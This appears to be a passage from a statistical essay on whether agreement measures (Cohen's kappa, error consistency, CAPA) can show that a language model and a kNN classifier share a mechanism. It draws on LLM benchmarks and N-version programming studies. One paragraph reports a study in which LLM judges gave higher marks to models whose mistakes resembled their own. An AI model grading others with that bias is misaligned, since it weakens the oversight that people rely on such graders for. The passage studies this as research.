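This may also explain why Claude Opus 4.6 failed on wide tables but the much smaller Gemma3-27B did not. Gemma3-27B was right on 90.1% of rows in Spambase, which has 57 columns, but it was given the relevant rows, while Claude Opus 4.6 had to find them among all the training data. The two studies used different tables and prompts, so this explanation is only plausible. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 just the eight nearest rows from Garnelo and Czarnecki's tables would test it directly.

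## Can predictors that work differently reach a high kappa?

Predictors that work differently can reach a high kappa under ordinary conditions. Quicksort and mergesort agree perfectly because both always sort correctly, and two imperfect predictors can similarly agree if both are accurate. They can also agree because some inputs are hard for any predictor, because the test inputs don't reveal their differences, or because they learned from the same data.

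### Both predictors are accurate

Label kappa doesn't correct for accuracy. Error consistency does, but it counts any two wrong answers as a match. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which avoids both problems. CAPA is the accuracy-adjusted agreement that Mishra and colleagues later used to compare answers across languages.

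CAPA has the same form as kappa:

CAPA = (O − E) / (1 − E)

Observed agreement, O, can account for how confident the models are. A language model gives each permitted answer a probability. For each question, Goel and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities for each answer and add up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would match if each picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities, and O is the average of these sums over all questions. If only the final answers are available, O is the share of questions on which the models match.

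Expected agreement, E, depends on the two accuracies, a₁ and a₂, and the number of possible answers, K:

E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (K − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong answer, if wrong answers fall evenly on the K − 1 wrong options. With two labels and final answers only, CAPA is the same as error consistency. For the six answers that gave a label kappa of 0.71 and an error consistency of 1, CAPA is 0.43. (Mishra and colleagues get 0.45 because they leave out the second term.)

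Goel and colleagues developed CAPA to study what happens when language models grade or train each other. Nine models judged other models' answers to exam questions and gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after an adjustment for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers.

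None of these findings depends on how the models work. But Goel and colleagues also cite the 2020 argument about image networks and infer that mistakes can be used as a proxy for mechanisms, which is a stronger claim than that argument supports.

Narnoli and Surdeanu do not report CAPA, but it can be estimated from their figures for ten demonstrations if the labels are equally common and wrong answers are spread evenly. On AG News, kNN was right on 88% of stories and GPT-4o-mini on 89%. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 78.8% of stories, for a label kappa of 0.72. The reported kappa of 0.87 corresponds to 90.3% agreement, so CAPA is (0.903 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788), or about 0.54. Accuracy therefore accounts for most of the "almost perfect" kappa, but the two predictors still agree a good deal more often than their accuracy explains.

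On News Category, the two predictors had accuracies of 0.82 and 0.87, which would give a label kappa of 0.68 if their errors were unrelated. The reported kappa is 0.67, so it shows no agreement beyond what the accuracies explain. However, the published percentages don't fit this kappa, and they imply 84% agreement and a CAPA of 0.44.

CAPA doesn't depend on how common each label is, so we can also estimate it for all six datasets from the percentages of matching labels.

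| Dataset | Matches if errors were unrelated | Actual matches | Label kappa | Estimated CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 79% | 91% | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| News Category | 72% | 84% | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| SST-2 | 68% | 72% | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Implicit Prompts | 66% | 93% | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| SemEval-2019 | 38% | 49% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| AuTexTification | 51% | 56% | 0.09 | 0.09 |

(The value for AG News is 0.58 here instead of 0.54 because the published figures are rounded.)

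On the film reviews in SST-2, accuracy explains nearly all of the agreement. Implicit Prompts, by contrast, has a low kappa but the highest CAPA of the six. Both predictors answer "offensive" to almost everything, so they are wrong on the same inoffensive texts. Two programs that always answered "offensive" would have a CAPA of 1, even if one was designed to do so and the other did so because of a bug. Label kappa removes only the agreement that comes from favouring the same label, and CAPA removes only the agreement that comes from accuracy.

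In every 1,000 AG News stories, kNN makes about 120 errors and GPT-4o-mini about 110. They give different labels on only about 98 stories, so at most 98 can have an error from just one of them. Both must therefore be wrong on at least 66 stories, compared with 13 if their errors were unrelated. The predictors clearly share errors, but there are several possible reasons for this.

### Some inputs are hard for every predictor

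Suppose two predictors have the same chance p of being right on any given input, where p is high for easy inputs and low for hard ones. For a given input, whether one is right is independent of whether the other is. Let m be the mean of p over all inputs and V its variance.

The chance that both are right is the average of p², which is m² + V. The chance that both are wrong is the average of (1 − p)², which is (1 − m)² + V. Observed agreement on right and wrong is the sum of the two:

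O = m² + (1 − m)² + 2V

Both predictors have accuracy m, so expected agreement is m² + (1 − m)². The difference O − E is then 2V, and 1 − E is 2m(1 − m), which gives

error consistency = V / (m(1 − m)).

If every input is equally hard, V and error consistency are both zero. Otherwise both are positive, even though the predictors have nothing in common except which inputs are hard for them.

| Chance of being right | Accuracy (m) | Error consistency |
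|---|---|---|
| 0.75 on every input | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.95 on half the inputs, 0.55 on the rest | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 1 on half the inputs, 0.5 on the rest | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.96 on 90% of inputs, 0.2 on the rest | 0.88 | 0.51 |

Difficulty can raise error consistency only up to a limit. If the chance of being right never falls below f, then V is at most (1 − m)(m − f), and error consistency is at most 1 − f/m. With two labels, random guessing is right half the time, so f is 0.5 for predictors that never do worse than guessing. If two such predictors are each right 85% of the time, difficulty can raise their error consistency to at most 0.41. Higher values require misleading inputs, on which both predictors are usually wrong.

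The last row of the table could describe AG News. Its labels are "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Sci/Tech", and a story about a software company's profits could reasonably be labeled "Business" or "Sci/Tech". If a tenth of the stories are like this and usually have the less obvious label, two predictors with the accuracies in the last row would both be wrong on about 65 stories in every 1,000, which is almost exactly the minimum for GPT-4o-mini and kNN. Narnoli and Surdeanu don't say which stories both predictors got wrong, so we can't tell whether this happened.

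Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the output is decided by majority vote. The method should be highly reliable if the programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs generally don't fail independently, even when the programmers have no contact with each other. For each input, they considered the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on it. For two programs picked at random, the covariance of their failures equals the variance of that share across inputs, which is the V in the formula above. The failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally likely to make a program fail.

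The effect can be large even when failures are rare. In one of their hypothetical populations, the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input caused more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A designer who assumed independence would expect five programs to bring the failure rate of the vote below one in a billion, but it would take 17.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random tests. Six programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests,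 two or more programs failed, about ten times the roughly 126 such tests expected if the programs failed independently.

Some pairs of programs shared far more failures than others. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed all of those and 613 more. Their error consistency is about 0.51. Another Virginia program failed 53 tests, but the same Irvine program passed all of them.

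About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may have been harder than others, and the students gave very similar answers when asked what had been difficult. They also suggest that people share certain misconceptions, or that testing had removed most of the faults unique to one program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a later analysis traced most of the coincident failures to a few categories of fault.

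A shared error can come from a small part of a program. In one case, more than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, all of them among the 231, because the algorithms around it were different. A positive kappa between these two programs would correctly indicate that they had something in common, but they shared a mistake in geometry rather than the whole procedure.

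### The test inputs do not separate the rules

Four of the students' programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but computers round numbers, so the two methods can give different answers in borderline cases. The fault caused only 71 to 206 failures per program in a million tests, and all four programs had already passed 200 random tests despite it. On a test set of ordinary size, kappa between the two methods would probably be 1.

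Similarly, all the nearest-neighbour rules give the same answer when all the neighbours have the same label. A language model that recognises the topic and ignores the neighbours will usually give that label too, because it is usually correct.

Kappa can therefore depend heavily on how many such inputs a test set contains. Suppose two rules always match when the neighbours are unanimous and match 60% of the time when they are mixed. With two equally common labels, the same two rules would give these results:

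| Inputs with unanimous neighbours | Agreement | Label kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.20 |
| Half | 80% | 0.60 |
| Nine in ten | 96% | 0.92 |

The rules are the same in every row. A researcher who reported only the last row would seem to have found almost perfect agreement between them.

About half of the AG News stories had unanimous demonstrations. Some neighbours are near-copies of the story to be labelled. In the O'Hare example from Narnoli and Surdeanu, the first neighbour has the same headline, so almost any method would give the two stories the same label. The 82% agreement on stories with mixed demonstrations corresponds to a kappa of about 0.76 if the labels are equally common. Stories with unanimous demonstrations therefore raise the overall kappa of 0.87 but don't account for all of it.

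Wang and colleagues' results on tables of numbers fit this pattern. When all eight neighbours had the same label, every language model's accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of kNN's, and larger differences appeared only when their labels differed.

Correcting for accuracy does not solve this problem, because when a point's neighbours all have the same wrong label, every rule that relies on them makes the same error.

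### The predictors learned from the same material

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they can pick up the same mistakes. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tests this directly, using official documents that their publishers later corrected. It asks five models 59 questions whose answers differ between the original and corrected texts. Of the answers that matched one of the two versions, 45% matched the erroneous one. All five models gave the erroneous answer on three questions. If each model had made such errors independently at the overall rate, we would expect about 0.02 such questions. The simplest explanation is that the models all learned from the same uncorrected text.

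Larger comparisons suggest that shared mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
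| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models with the same base architecture matched about 8 percentage points more often, and models from the same company about 7 points more often. Both effects are small compared with the average agreement above chance, which was about 30 points, so most of that agreement must have some other source, such as shared training data or wrong answers that any model is likely to pick. More accurate models had more errors in common, as Goel and colleagues also found.

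Choosing models from different families only partly reduces the overlap in their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, applied simple classifiers to each model's internal activity to judge whether claims were true. Errors correlated at 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the models was right on 98.4%.

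Some apparent shared errors come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, a researcher will count this as a shared error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and lists such flaws as one possible reason for their shared errors. One question had B as the official answer, but every model answered D.

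*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six GPQA questions on which four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer, and classes four of the six as genuine errors. In one of these, all the models gave an energy as 1900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. This shared convention about units is very little evidence of how the models did the calculation.

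A language model and a kNN script have less in common than two language models, but in the text study they had the same demonstrations. This gives another explanation for the 66 or more shared errors on AG News. Suppose the collection has several reports of one event, most labelled "Business", and the test story is labelled "World". kNN will predict "Business" from the neighbours' labels. GPT-4o-mini may copy those labels too, or it may independently classify the story as business from its text. Either way, both predictors get the story wrong.

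### Agreement on the same wrong answer

A researcher who wants to infer mechanism from agreement can still reasonably argue that shared wrong answers, corrected for accuracy, are much better evidence than label kappa. There is usually one right answer and several wrong ones, so matching wrong answers are harder to explain without a shared mechanism, and in extreme cases they can be very convincing.

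Kim and colleagues found such a case on HELM. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 3,090 questions, or 22% of the total. They chose the same wrong answer on all but about four of these (99.87%). A typical pair would have differed on more than 1,200. Two Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, matched on 97% of their shared errors. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models, but it is hard to see how two unrelated models could agree so closely.

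The typical figure of 60% is much weaker evidence. The chance level is 33% only if all three wrong options are equally attractive, which is rarely true of a well-written question. If one wrong option attracts three-quarters of the wrong answers and the other two share the rest equally, two unrelated predictors will match on 59% of the questions that both get wrong, so tempting wrong options could explain the whole average.

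Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a baseline that allows for this. They compared 38 language models on ten benchmarks, and for each pair they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. The expected value is

E = h × w₁w₂ / (w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂),

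where w₁ and w₂ are the two models' error rates, and h is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. They estimated h from the other 36 models. If both models are wrong 40% of the time and h is 0.5, the expected value is 0.125. A pair scores above zero only if it matches more often than this.

Tieman and Markou then tested whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. They took the models' replies to 100 unrelated open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' replies compressed together, which depends on how many patterns the texts share. Pairs whose replies shared fewer patterns gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, after adjustments for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22. They describe their measure as a relation between outputs, which could reflect the models' weights, later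 training, prompts or sampling settings, and write that "finite observations do not identify a unique mechanism".

The baseline allows for tempting wrong answers, but w₁ and w₂ are averages over all questions, so two unrelated models can still score above zero if some questions are hard for every model. If all 38 models learned the same false fact, their agreement on it raises h and counts as chance. The score therefore mostly measures what two models share beyond what the whole group has in common, and its meaning depends on which models are in the group.

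Comparing kNN with predictors that never see the neighbours, such as GPT-4o-mini without demonstrations, would help explain the errors that kNN and GPT-4o-mini share on AG News. If those predictors gave the same wrong labels as kNN on the same stories, difficult stories or doubtful labels would be enough to explain the shared errors. If they didn't, GPT-4o-mini probably took its wrong labels from the neighbours, though it might have done so by counting the neighbours' labels, weighting them by similarity or copying the closest neighbour's label.

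## Does a low kappa rule out a shared mechanism?

A low kappa does not by itself show that two predictors use different mechanisms. Kappa can also be low because the predictors differ in accuracy, because nearly all the inputs have the same label, or because the test set is small. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as a necessary condition for a similar strategy, so they conclude from an error consistency of zero that two strategies differ. This seems safer than concluding from a high value that two strategies are the same, because one procedure applied twice to the same input should give the same answer. However, language models often give different answers to the same question.

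### Unequal accuracies

On the film reviews in SST-2, kNN was right 72% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 92%. So on at least 20% of all the reviews, GPT-4o-mini was right and kNN was wrong, which means the two were both right or both wrong on at most 80%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.72 × 0.92 + 0.28 × 0.08, or 0.685. Error consistency therefore cannot exceed (0.80 − 0.685) / (1 − 0.685), which is about 0.37.

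If a₁ is the lower accuracy and a₂ the higher, the largest possible value is

2a₁(1 − a₂) / [a₁(1 − a₂) + a₂(1 − a₁)].

| Lower accuracy | Higher accuracy | Highest possible error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The estimated error consistency between kNN and GPT-4o-mini on these reviews was 0.11, which is close to zero but nearly a third of the maximum.

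In the copying model of Klein and colleagues, kappa equals the copying rate p when both predictors use each label equally often. If they don't, the general result is

κ = p × (1 − Σ P₁(y)²) / (1 − Σ P₁(y)P₂(y)),

where P₁ gives the label rates of the predictor being copied and P₂ those of the copier. For error consistency, the two labels are "right" and "wrong". Suppose kNN copied GPT-4o-mini's success or failure on 78% of the reviews and was wrong on all the others. It would then be right on 72% of them, as it was. The fraction in the formula is 0.47, so kappa would be only 0.37 despite all the copying. If GPT-4o-mini copied kNN instead, the fraction would be 1.28, and the same kappa would mean copying on only 29% of the reviews.

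Klein and colleagues recommend avoiding this problem by comparing models with people on images that people get right half the time. The fraction is then 1, and kappa equals the rate at which a model copies people, whatever the model's accuracy. With other images, a model can seem less like people just because it is more accurate. They also point out that in the 2021 vision experiments, people's accuracies were closer to each other's than to the models', so the maximum possible kappa was higher between two people than between a person and a model.

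Error consistency is zero if one predictor is right on every input and the other is not, because observed and expected agreement both equal the second predictor's accuracy. It is undefined if both are always right. Suppose a language model labels 50 easy stories twice, with no errors in one run and one error in the other. The two runs match on 49 stories, but their error consistency is zero. Both runs come from the same model, so zero error consistency does not always mean different strategies.

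### Most inputs have the same label

Here are two invented results for 100 reviews. The predictors match on 90 reviews in both cases.

| | Both "positive" | Both "negative" | Only A "positive" | Only B "positive" | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly positive | 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.905 | −0.05 |
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.80 |

Medical statisticians have known about this effect for decades, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* calls it "paradox 1". *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a real example, in which two examiners checked 60 eyes for a particular sign and agreed on 53. Both answered "yes" for 52 eyes and "no" for one, and kappa was 0.18. In the paper's rebalanced version of the data, with 27 shared "yes" answers and 26 shared "no" answers, kappa was 0.77.

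A shared mechanism can produce both rows of the table of reviews. Suppose two predictors follow the same rule, but each departs from it on a random 5% of reviews. If the rule labels every review "positive", both will answer "positive" on about 90 of 100 reviews and they will differ on nearly all the rest, so kappa will be about zero. If the rule labels half of the reviews "negative", the same error rate gives a kappa of 0.81.

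The low kappa still shows that the two predictors did not label the same reviews negative. But if the rule never returns "negative" on this test set, the test cannot show whether the predictors would agree on reviews that the rule would label negative.

Kappa can also be lower when both predictors favor the same label. Suppose two predictors match on 70 of 100 reviews. If both answer "positive" 70 times, expected agreement is 0.58 and kappa is 0.29. If one answers "positive" 70 times and the other 40 times, expected agreement is 0.46 and kappa is higher, at 0.44, even though the two differ more in how often they use each label.

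The Implicit Prompts dataset, where GPT-4o-mini and kNN had a kappa of only 0.33, has the same problem as the mostly positive reviews. If both predictors answered "not offensive" equally often, Narnoli and Surdeanu's figures imply that at least one of them gave that answer on only about 150 of the 1,655 texts, and that both gave it on about 35. The low kappa therefore depends on a small part of the dataset.

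### Fifty texts are too few

On the 50 sampled AG News stories, GPT-4o-mini's kappa was 0.87 with kNN and 0.84 with logistic regression. A rough standard error for kappa on n inputs is

SE = √(O(1 − O) / n) / (1 − E).

With an observed agreement of 0.90, an expected agreement of 0.25 and 50 stories, the standard error is about 0.06. The 95% confidence interval around 0.87 therefore runs from about 0.76 to 0.98, which includes 0.84.

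This is Cohen's formula, which treats expected agreement as known exactly. Geirhos and colleagues note that statisticians later showed Cohen's interval to be wrong, although influential papers still use it. A corrected formula gives the same result here because the four labels are about equally common, but the two formulas can differ when the labels are unbalanced.

Comparing the two intervals isn't quite the right test either, because both kappas use the same stories and the same answers from GPT-4o-mini. A paired bootstrap takes this into account:

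1. Draw 50 stories at random from the 50, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep the three predictors' answers to each story together, and compute both kappas and the difference between them.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval.

If the interval includes zero, the data do not show which classifier is closer to the language model.

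kNN's lead on AG News amounts to one story. Suppose this was the only story on which one classifier matched GPT-4o-mini and the other did not, which is the best case for kNN. A resample would still leave it out with a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, and the difference would then be about zero. The 95% interval would therefore include zero even in this case. If the classifiers differed in this way on 6% of stories, it would take about 570 stories to detect such a small lead. Narnoli and Surdeanu ran all the predictors on 1,001 AG News stories, so they could make this comparison without any new experiments.

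Klein and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the 2021 vision results with a bootstrap, resampling the trials 10,000 times and repeating the whole calculation each time. Kendall's tau between the original ranking of models and the resampled one averaged 0.88, so about 94% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. (Klein and colleagues report 88%, but tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order.) The broad ranking is therefore fairly stable.

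They also examined Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain, based partly on error consistency with people. Brain-Score doesn't store the models' individual answers, so they simulated those answers with the copying model. CLIP was clearly first, but any of the other top ten models could have been second.

Small tests can also bias kappa downwards. If accuracy is close to 100% and there are few trials, one predictor will often be right on every input in the sample, which makes error consistency zero. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%, as well as at least 1,000 trials. This doesn't quite fit their other advice that people should be right half the time. The 75% figure follows the usual practice in experiments on perception, which is partly meant to keep participants motivated. Motivation isn't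 a concern with software, but a predictor that is right half the time on a task with two labels may only be guessing.

### How often does a language model agree with itself?

Self-agreement is the kappa between two runs of the same predictor on the same inputs. For a kNN script it is 1, unless the script breaks ties at random. A language model normally picks each word at random according to its probability, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely words. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely word, but rounding differences in the hardware can still change its answer.

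Runs with the same prompt can agree closely. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), 12 language models judged other models' answers five times at temperature 0, and raw agreement between the runs was always at least 95.5%.

Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, had six models sort 428 software problem reports into faults in the project's own code, faults from outside it, and reports that did not describe a fault. They ran each of three prompts three times at a temperature of 0.2. Fleiss' kappa, a coefficient for more than two raters, was between 0.80 and 0.96 across the three runs, with an average of 0.88. The runs varied most on the hardest category, faults from outside the project's code, which the models misclassified about half the time.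 All three runs agreed on only 80% of these faults, compared with 94% of faults in the project's own code.

Other tasks give much lower values. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured agreement between three runs of the same model on MTBench, a benchmark on which language models judge other models' replies. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same judgement in all three runs only 61% of the time.

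*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of temperature on agreement. When five models judged 100 samples five times, Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 at a temperature close to zero and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7.

They also kept the temperature close to zero and changed only the wording of the prompt, such as asking whether a reply was "understandable" or "clear and easy to comprehend". Human reviewers checked that the new wordings kept the meaning, but Fleiss' kappa across five wordings averaged only 0.40 in their main results (the paper's text also gives 0.24). Kappa was just as low on the yes-or-no questions, with averages between 0.26 and 0.39, so the low agreement can't be due only to the tasks scored from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, where ordinary kappa counts a one-point difference as a complete disagreement.

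Two different models can agree with each other more than one model agrees with itself. Subasic and colleagues found a kappa of 0.82 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 on fairly objective tasks, such as judging whether an answer is correct. On similar tasks, GPT-4o's agreement with itself across different wordings was only 0.47 to 0.55. The comparison is rough because the two results may cover different datasets.

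Wording mattered less in *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether 1,000 work tasks were exposed to automation. When the prompt was reworded in three ways, the model gave the original label for 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the tasks. Half of the tasks were originally labeled "exposed", so chance agreement is 0.5 and the kappas are about 0.77, 0.74 and 0.69. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found larger differences in a test of sorting questions by type, where agreement between equivalent prompts varied by more than 40 percentage points.

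The position of the demonstrations in the prompt can change a model's answers, as can their order. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) counts how many answers change when the same block of demonstrations moves to another position. The count can be high even if accuracy hardly changes, because new errors and new correct answers cancel out.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found the same pattern after adding about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before each question. Mistral Large 3's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fell by only 1.8 percentage points overall, but it fell by 52 points, after correction for random variation, on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by only 11 points on its worst-affected tenth. The affected questions differed between models. Two models with the same mechanism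 could therefore disagree more often if their prompts contained different irrelevant text.

It is less clear whether two networks have the same mechanism if they differ only in the random choices made during training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of five sizes, with ten runs for each size. The runs used the same design and data, but different starting weights and data order. At the end of training, the runs had mostly similar accuracy, but kappa between their answers to multiple-choice questions was only about 0.5. Kappa had peaked at about 0.7 early in training, when the models were just starting to give non-random answers. Other studies suggest that language models at this stage rely mainly on how common each word is. The runs may therefore have agreed most while they all used the same crude method, and later learned procedures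 that differed in detail.

Even two versions of kNN make different predictions if their settings differ. On SemEval-2019, Narnoli and Surdeanu measured an accuracy of 0.39 for kNN with one neighbour and 0.48 with 20. At those accuracies, error consistency between the two versions cannot exceed 0.82. Changing how kNN measures similarity can lower this limit further. Using text embeddings reduced kNN's accuracy by about 16 percentage points on Wang and colleagues' tables. For two versions with accuracies of 85% and 69%, the limit is 0.56.

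### The highest kappa a noisy predictor can reach

Self-agreement limits how well a language model can agree with any fixed rule, including the one it follows. Suppose that on each input the model follows a rule with probability q and otherwise draws a label at random, with each label as likely as it is in the rule's outputs. This is the copying model with the rule as the predictor being copied, so kappa between the language model and the rule is q.

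Now compare two runs of the model. Both follow the rule with probability q², and then they always match. Otherwise at least one label is random, and they match with probability S, the sum of the squared label rates. Observed agreement is therefore

O = q² + (1 − q²)S.

Expected agreement is S, so kappa between the two runs, the model's self-agreement, is q². The highest kappa the model can have with the rule is the square root of its self-agreement, so a model with a self-agreement of 0.81 can reach 0.90. If two noisy models follow the same rule with probabilities q₁ and q₂, kappa between them is q₁q₂, which is lower than either model's kappa with the rule.

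In practice a model's answers vary more on hard inputs, as Gupta and colleagues found, so q should differ between inputs. If the labels are equally common among easy and hard inputs, kappa with the rule is the average of q, and self-agreement is the average of q². Since q is between 0 and 1, q² is never larger than q, so self-agreement cannot exceed kappa with the rule. The square of an average is also never larger than the average of the squares, so the square root remains the upper limit:

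self-agreement ≤ kappa with the rule ≤ √self-agreement.

Kappa equals the lower limit when the model always follows the rule on some inputs and always guesses on the others. It equals the upper limit when the model is equally unreliable on all inputs. Here are the limits for some of the measured values, treating Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha as self-agreement:

| Source of variation | Self-agreement | Kappa with the rule if the model follows it |
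|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs at temperature 0.2, problem reports | 0.88 | 0.88 to 0.94 |
| Repeated runs at temperature 0.7, judging answers | 0.39 | 0.39 to 0.62 |
| Repeated runs of Llama 3.1, MTBench | 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.51 |
| Reworded prompts, judging answers | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.63 |
| Least consistent rewording, work tasks | 0.69 | 0.69 to 0.83 |

A language model that follows kNN could therefore have a kappa of 0.5 with it on the judging tasks at a temperature of 0.7. On the problem reports at a temperature of 0.2, a kappa of 0.5 would be far too low for a model that follows kNN.

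Brain-Score makes a similar adjustment by dividing each network's kappa with people by the kappa between people. But the kappa between people depends on both how consistent each person is and how much people differ from one another.

### What a low kappa can rule out

The lower limit gives a testable version of the necessity claim. If a predictor follows a rule apart from independent random slips, its kappa with the rule should be at least as high as its self-agreement, allowing for sampling error. A kappa clearly below self-agreement is evidence that the predictor does not follow the rule.

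GPT-4o-mini fails this test for plain kNN on the film reviews. Narnoli and Surdeanu don't report its self-agreement, but its accuracy gives a lower bound. If each run is right on 92% of the reviews, two runs must both be right on at least 84%. The two labels are about equally common, so self-agreement must be at least (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.68. GPT-4o-mini's kappa with kNN was only 0.44, too low for a model that counts its neighbours' labels and makes occasional random errors.

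The result for machine-generated text in AuTexTification supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o-mini's kappa with kNN was 0.09, but on a sample of 50 texts, the kappa between its answers with no demonstrations and its answers with ten poor ones was 0.96. If its answers are about as stable with the usual demonstrations, random variation cannot explain the low kappa with kNN.

On AG News, the same calculation from accuracy gives a self-agreement of at least 0.71, and the kappa of 0.87 with kNN is above that. Whether 0.87 is too low for plain kNN depends on GPT-4o-mini's actual self-agreement. If two runs with the same prompts had a kappa of 0.96, it would be too low, even though this is the dataset where the resemblance is strongest. Running GPT-4o-mini a second time on the 1,001 stories would provide the missing figure and would be cheap.

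These tests apply only to one version of kNN, with a fixed number of neighbours and a fixed similarity measure. A language model might use a different similarity measure and make the same "mistakes" in every run. Its self-agreement would then be close to 1, but its kappa with a kNN script based on Sentence-BERT could be much lower, even if both gave each input the label of its nearest neighbour.

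A low kappa cannot rule out nearest-neighbour methods in general. For any set of answers, some measure of similarity will make kNN reproduce them, as long as every label appears among the examples, because the measure can place each input next to an example with the required label. The claim that a language model works like kNN is only testable if researchers specify the measure of similarity independently of the answers they want to explain.

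## Which behavioural tests separate mechanisms that usually agree?

An ordinary test set may contain hardly any discriminating inputs, so rules that work very differently can agree on nearly all of it.

Suppose two classifiers learn from twelve labelled points on a line.

| Label | Positions of the examples |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 8.4, 8.5, 8.6 |
| B | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 |

Three of the A's lie among the B's. For a new point at 8.5, a 3-nearest-neighbour rule (3-NN) uses the examples at 8.4, 8.5 and 8.6 and predicts A. Logistic regression can split the line at only one point. The best fit puts that split at about 7.2, with A to the left and B to the right, so it predicts B.

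Suppose the rules disagree on every island input and agree on all other inputs, and island inputs make up 2% of a test set. Observed agreement is then 0.98. If each rule uses both labels about equally often, expected agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.96.

Kappa on the island inputs alone would be 0, which is easy to misread because the two rules never agree there. 3-NN always answers A and logistic regression always answers B, so observed and expected agreement are both zero. The rules also disagree between 4.5 and 7.2, where 3-NN answers B and logistic regression answers A. If half the inputs came from that stretch and half from the island, observed agreement would still be zero, but kappa would be −1. Researchers who choose their inputs should therefore report observed agreement alongside kappa.

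On the mixed test set, a language model that followed 3-NN perfectly would have a kappa of 1 with 3-NN and 0.96 with logistic regression. A model's kappa with one rule could not exceed its kappa with the other by more than 0.04, and in a sample of 50 inputs, that difference would come from a single input.

### Finding inputs that separate the rules

If the rival mechanisms are simple scripts, a researcher can run them on a huge pool of texts with very little compute, even if the texts have no labels, and send the language model only the texts on which the scripts disagree.

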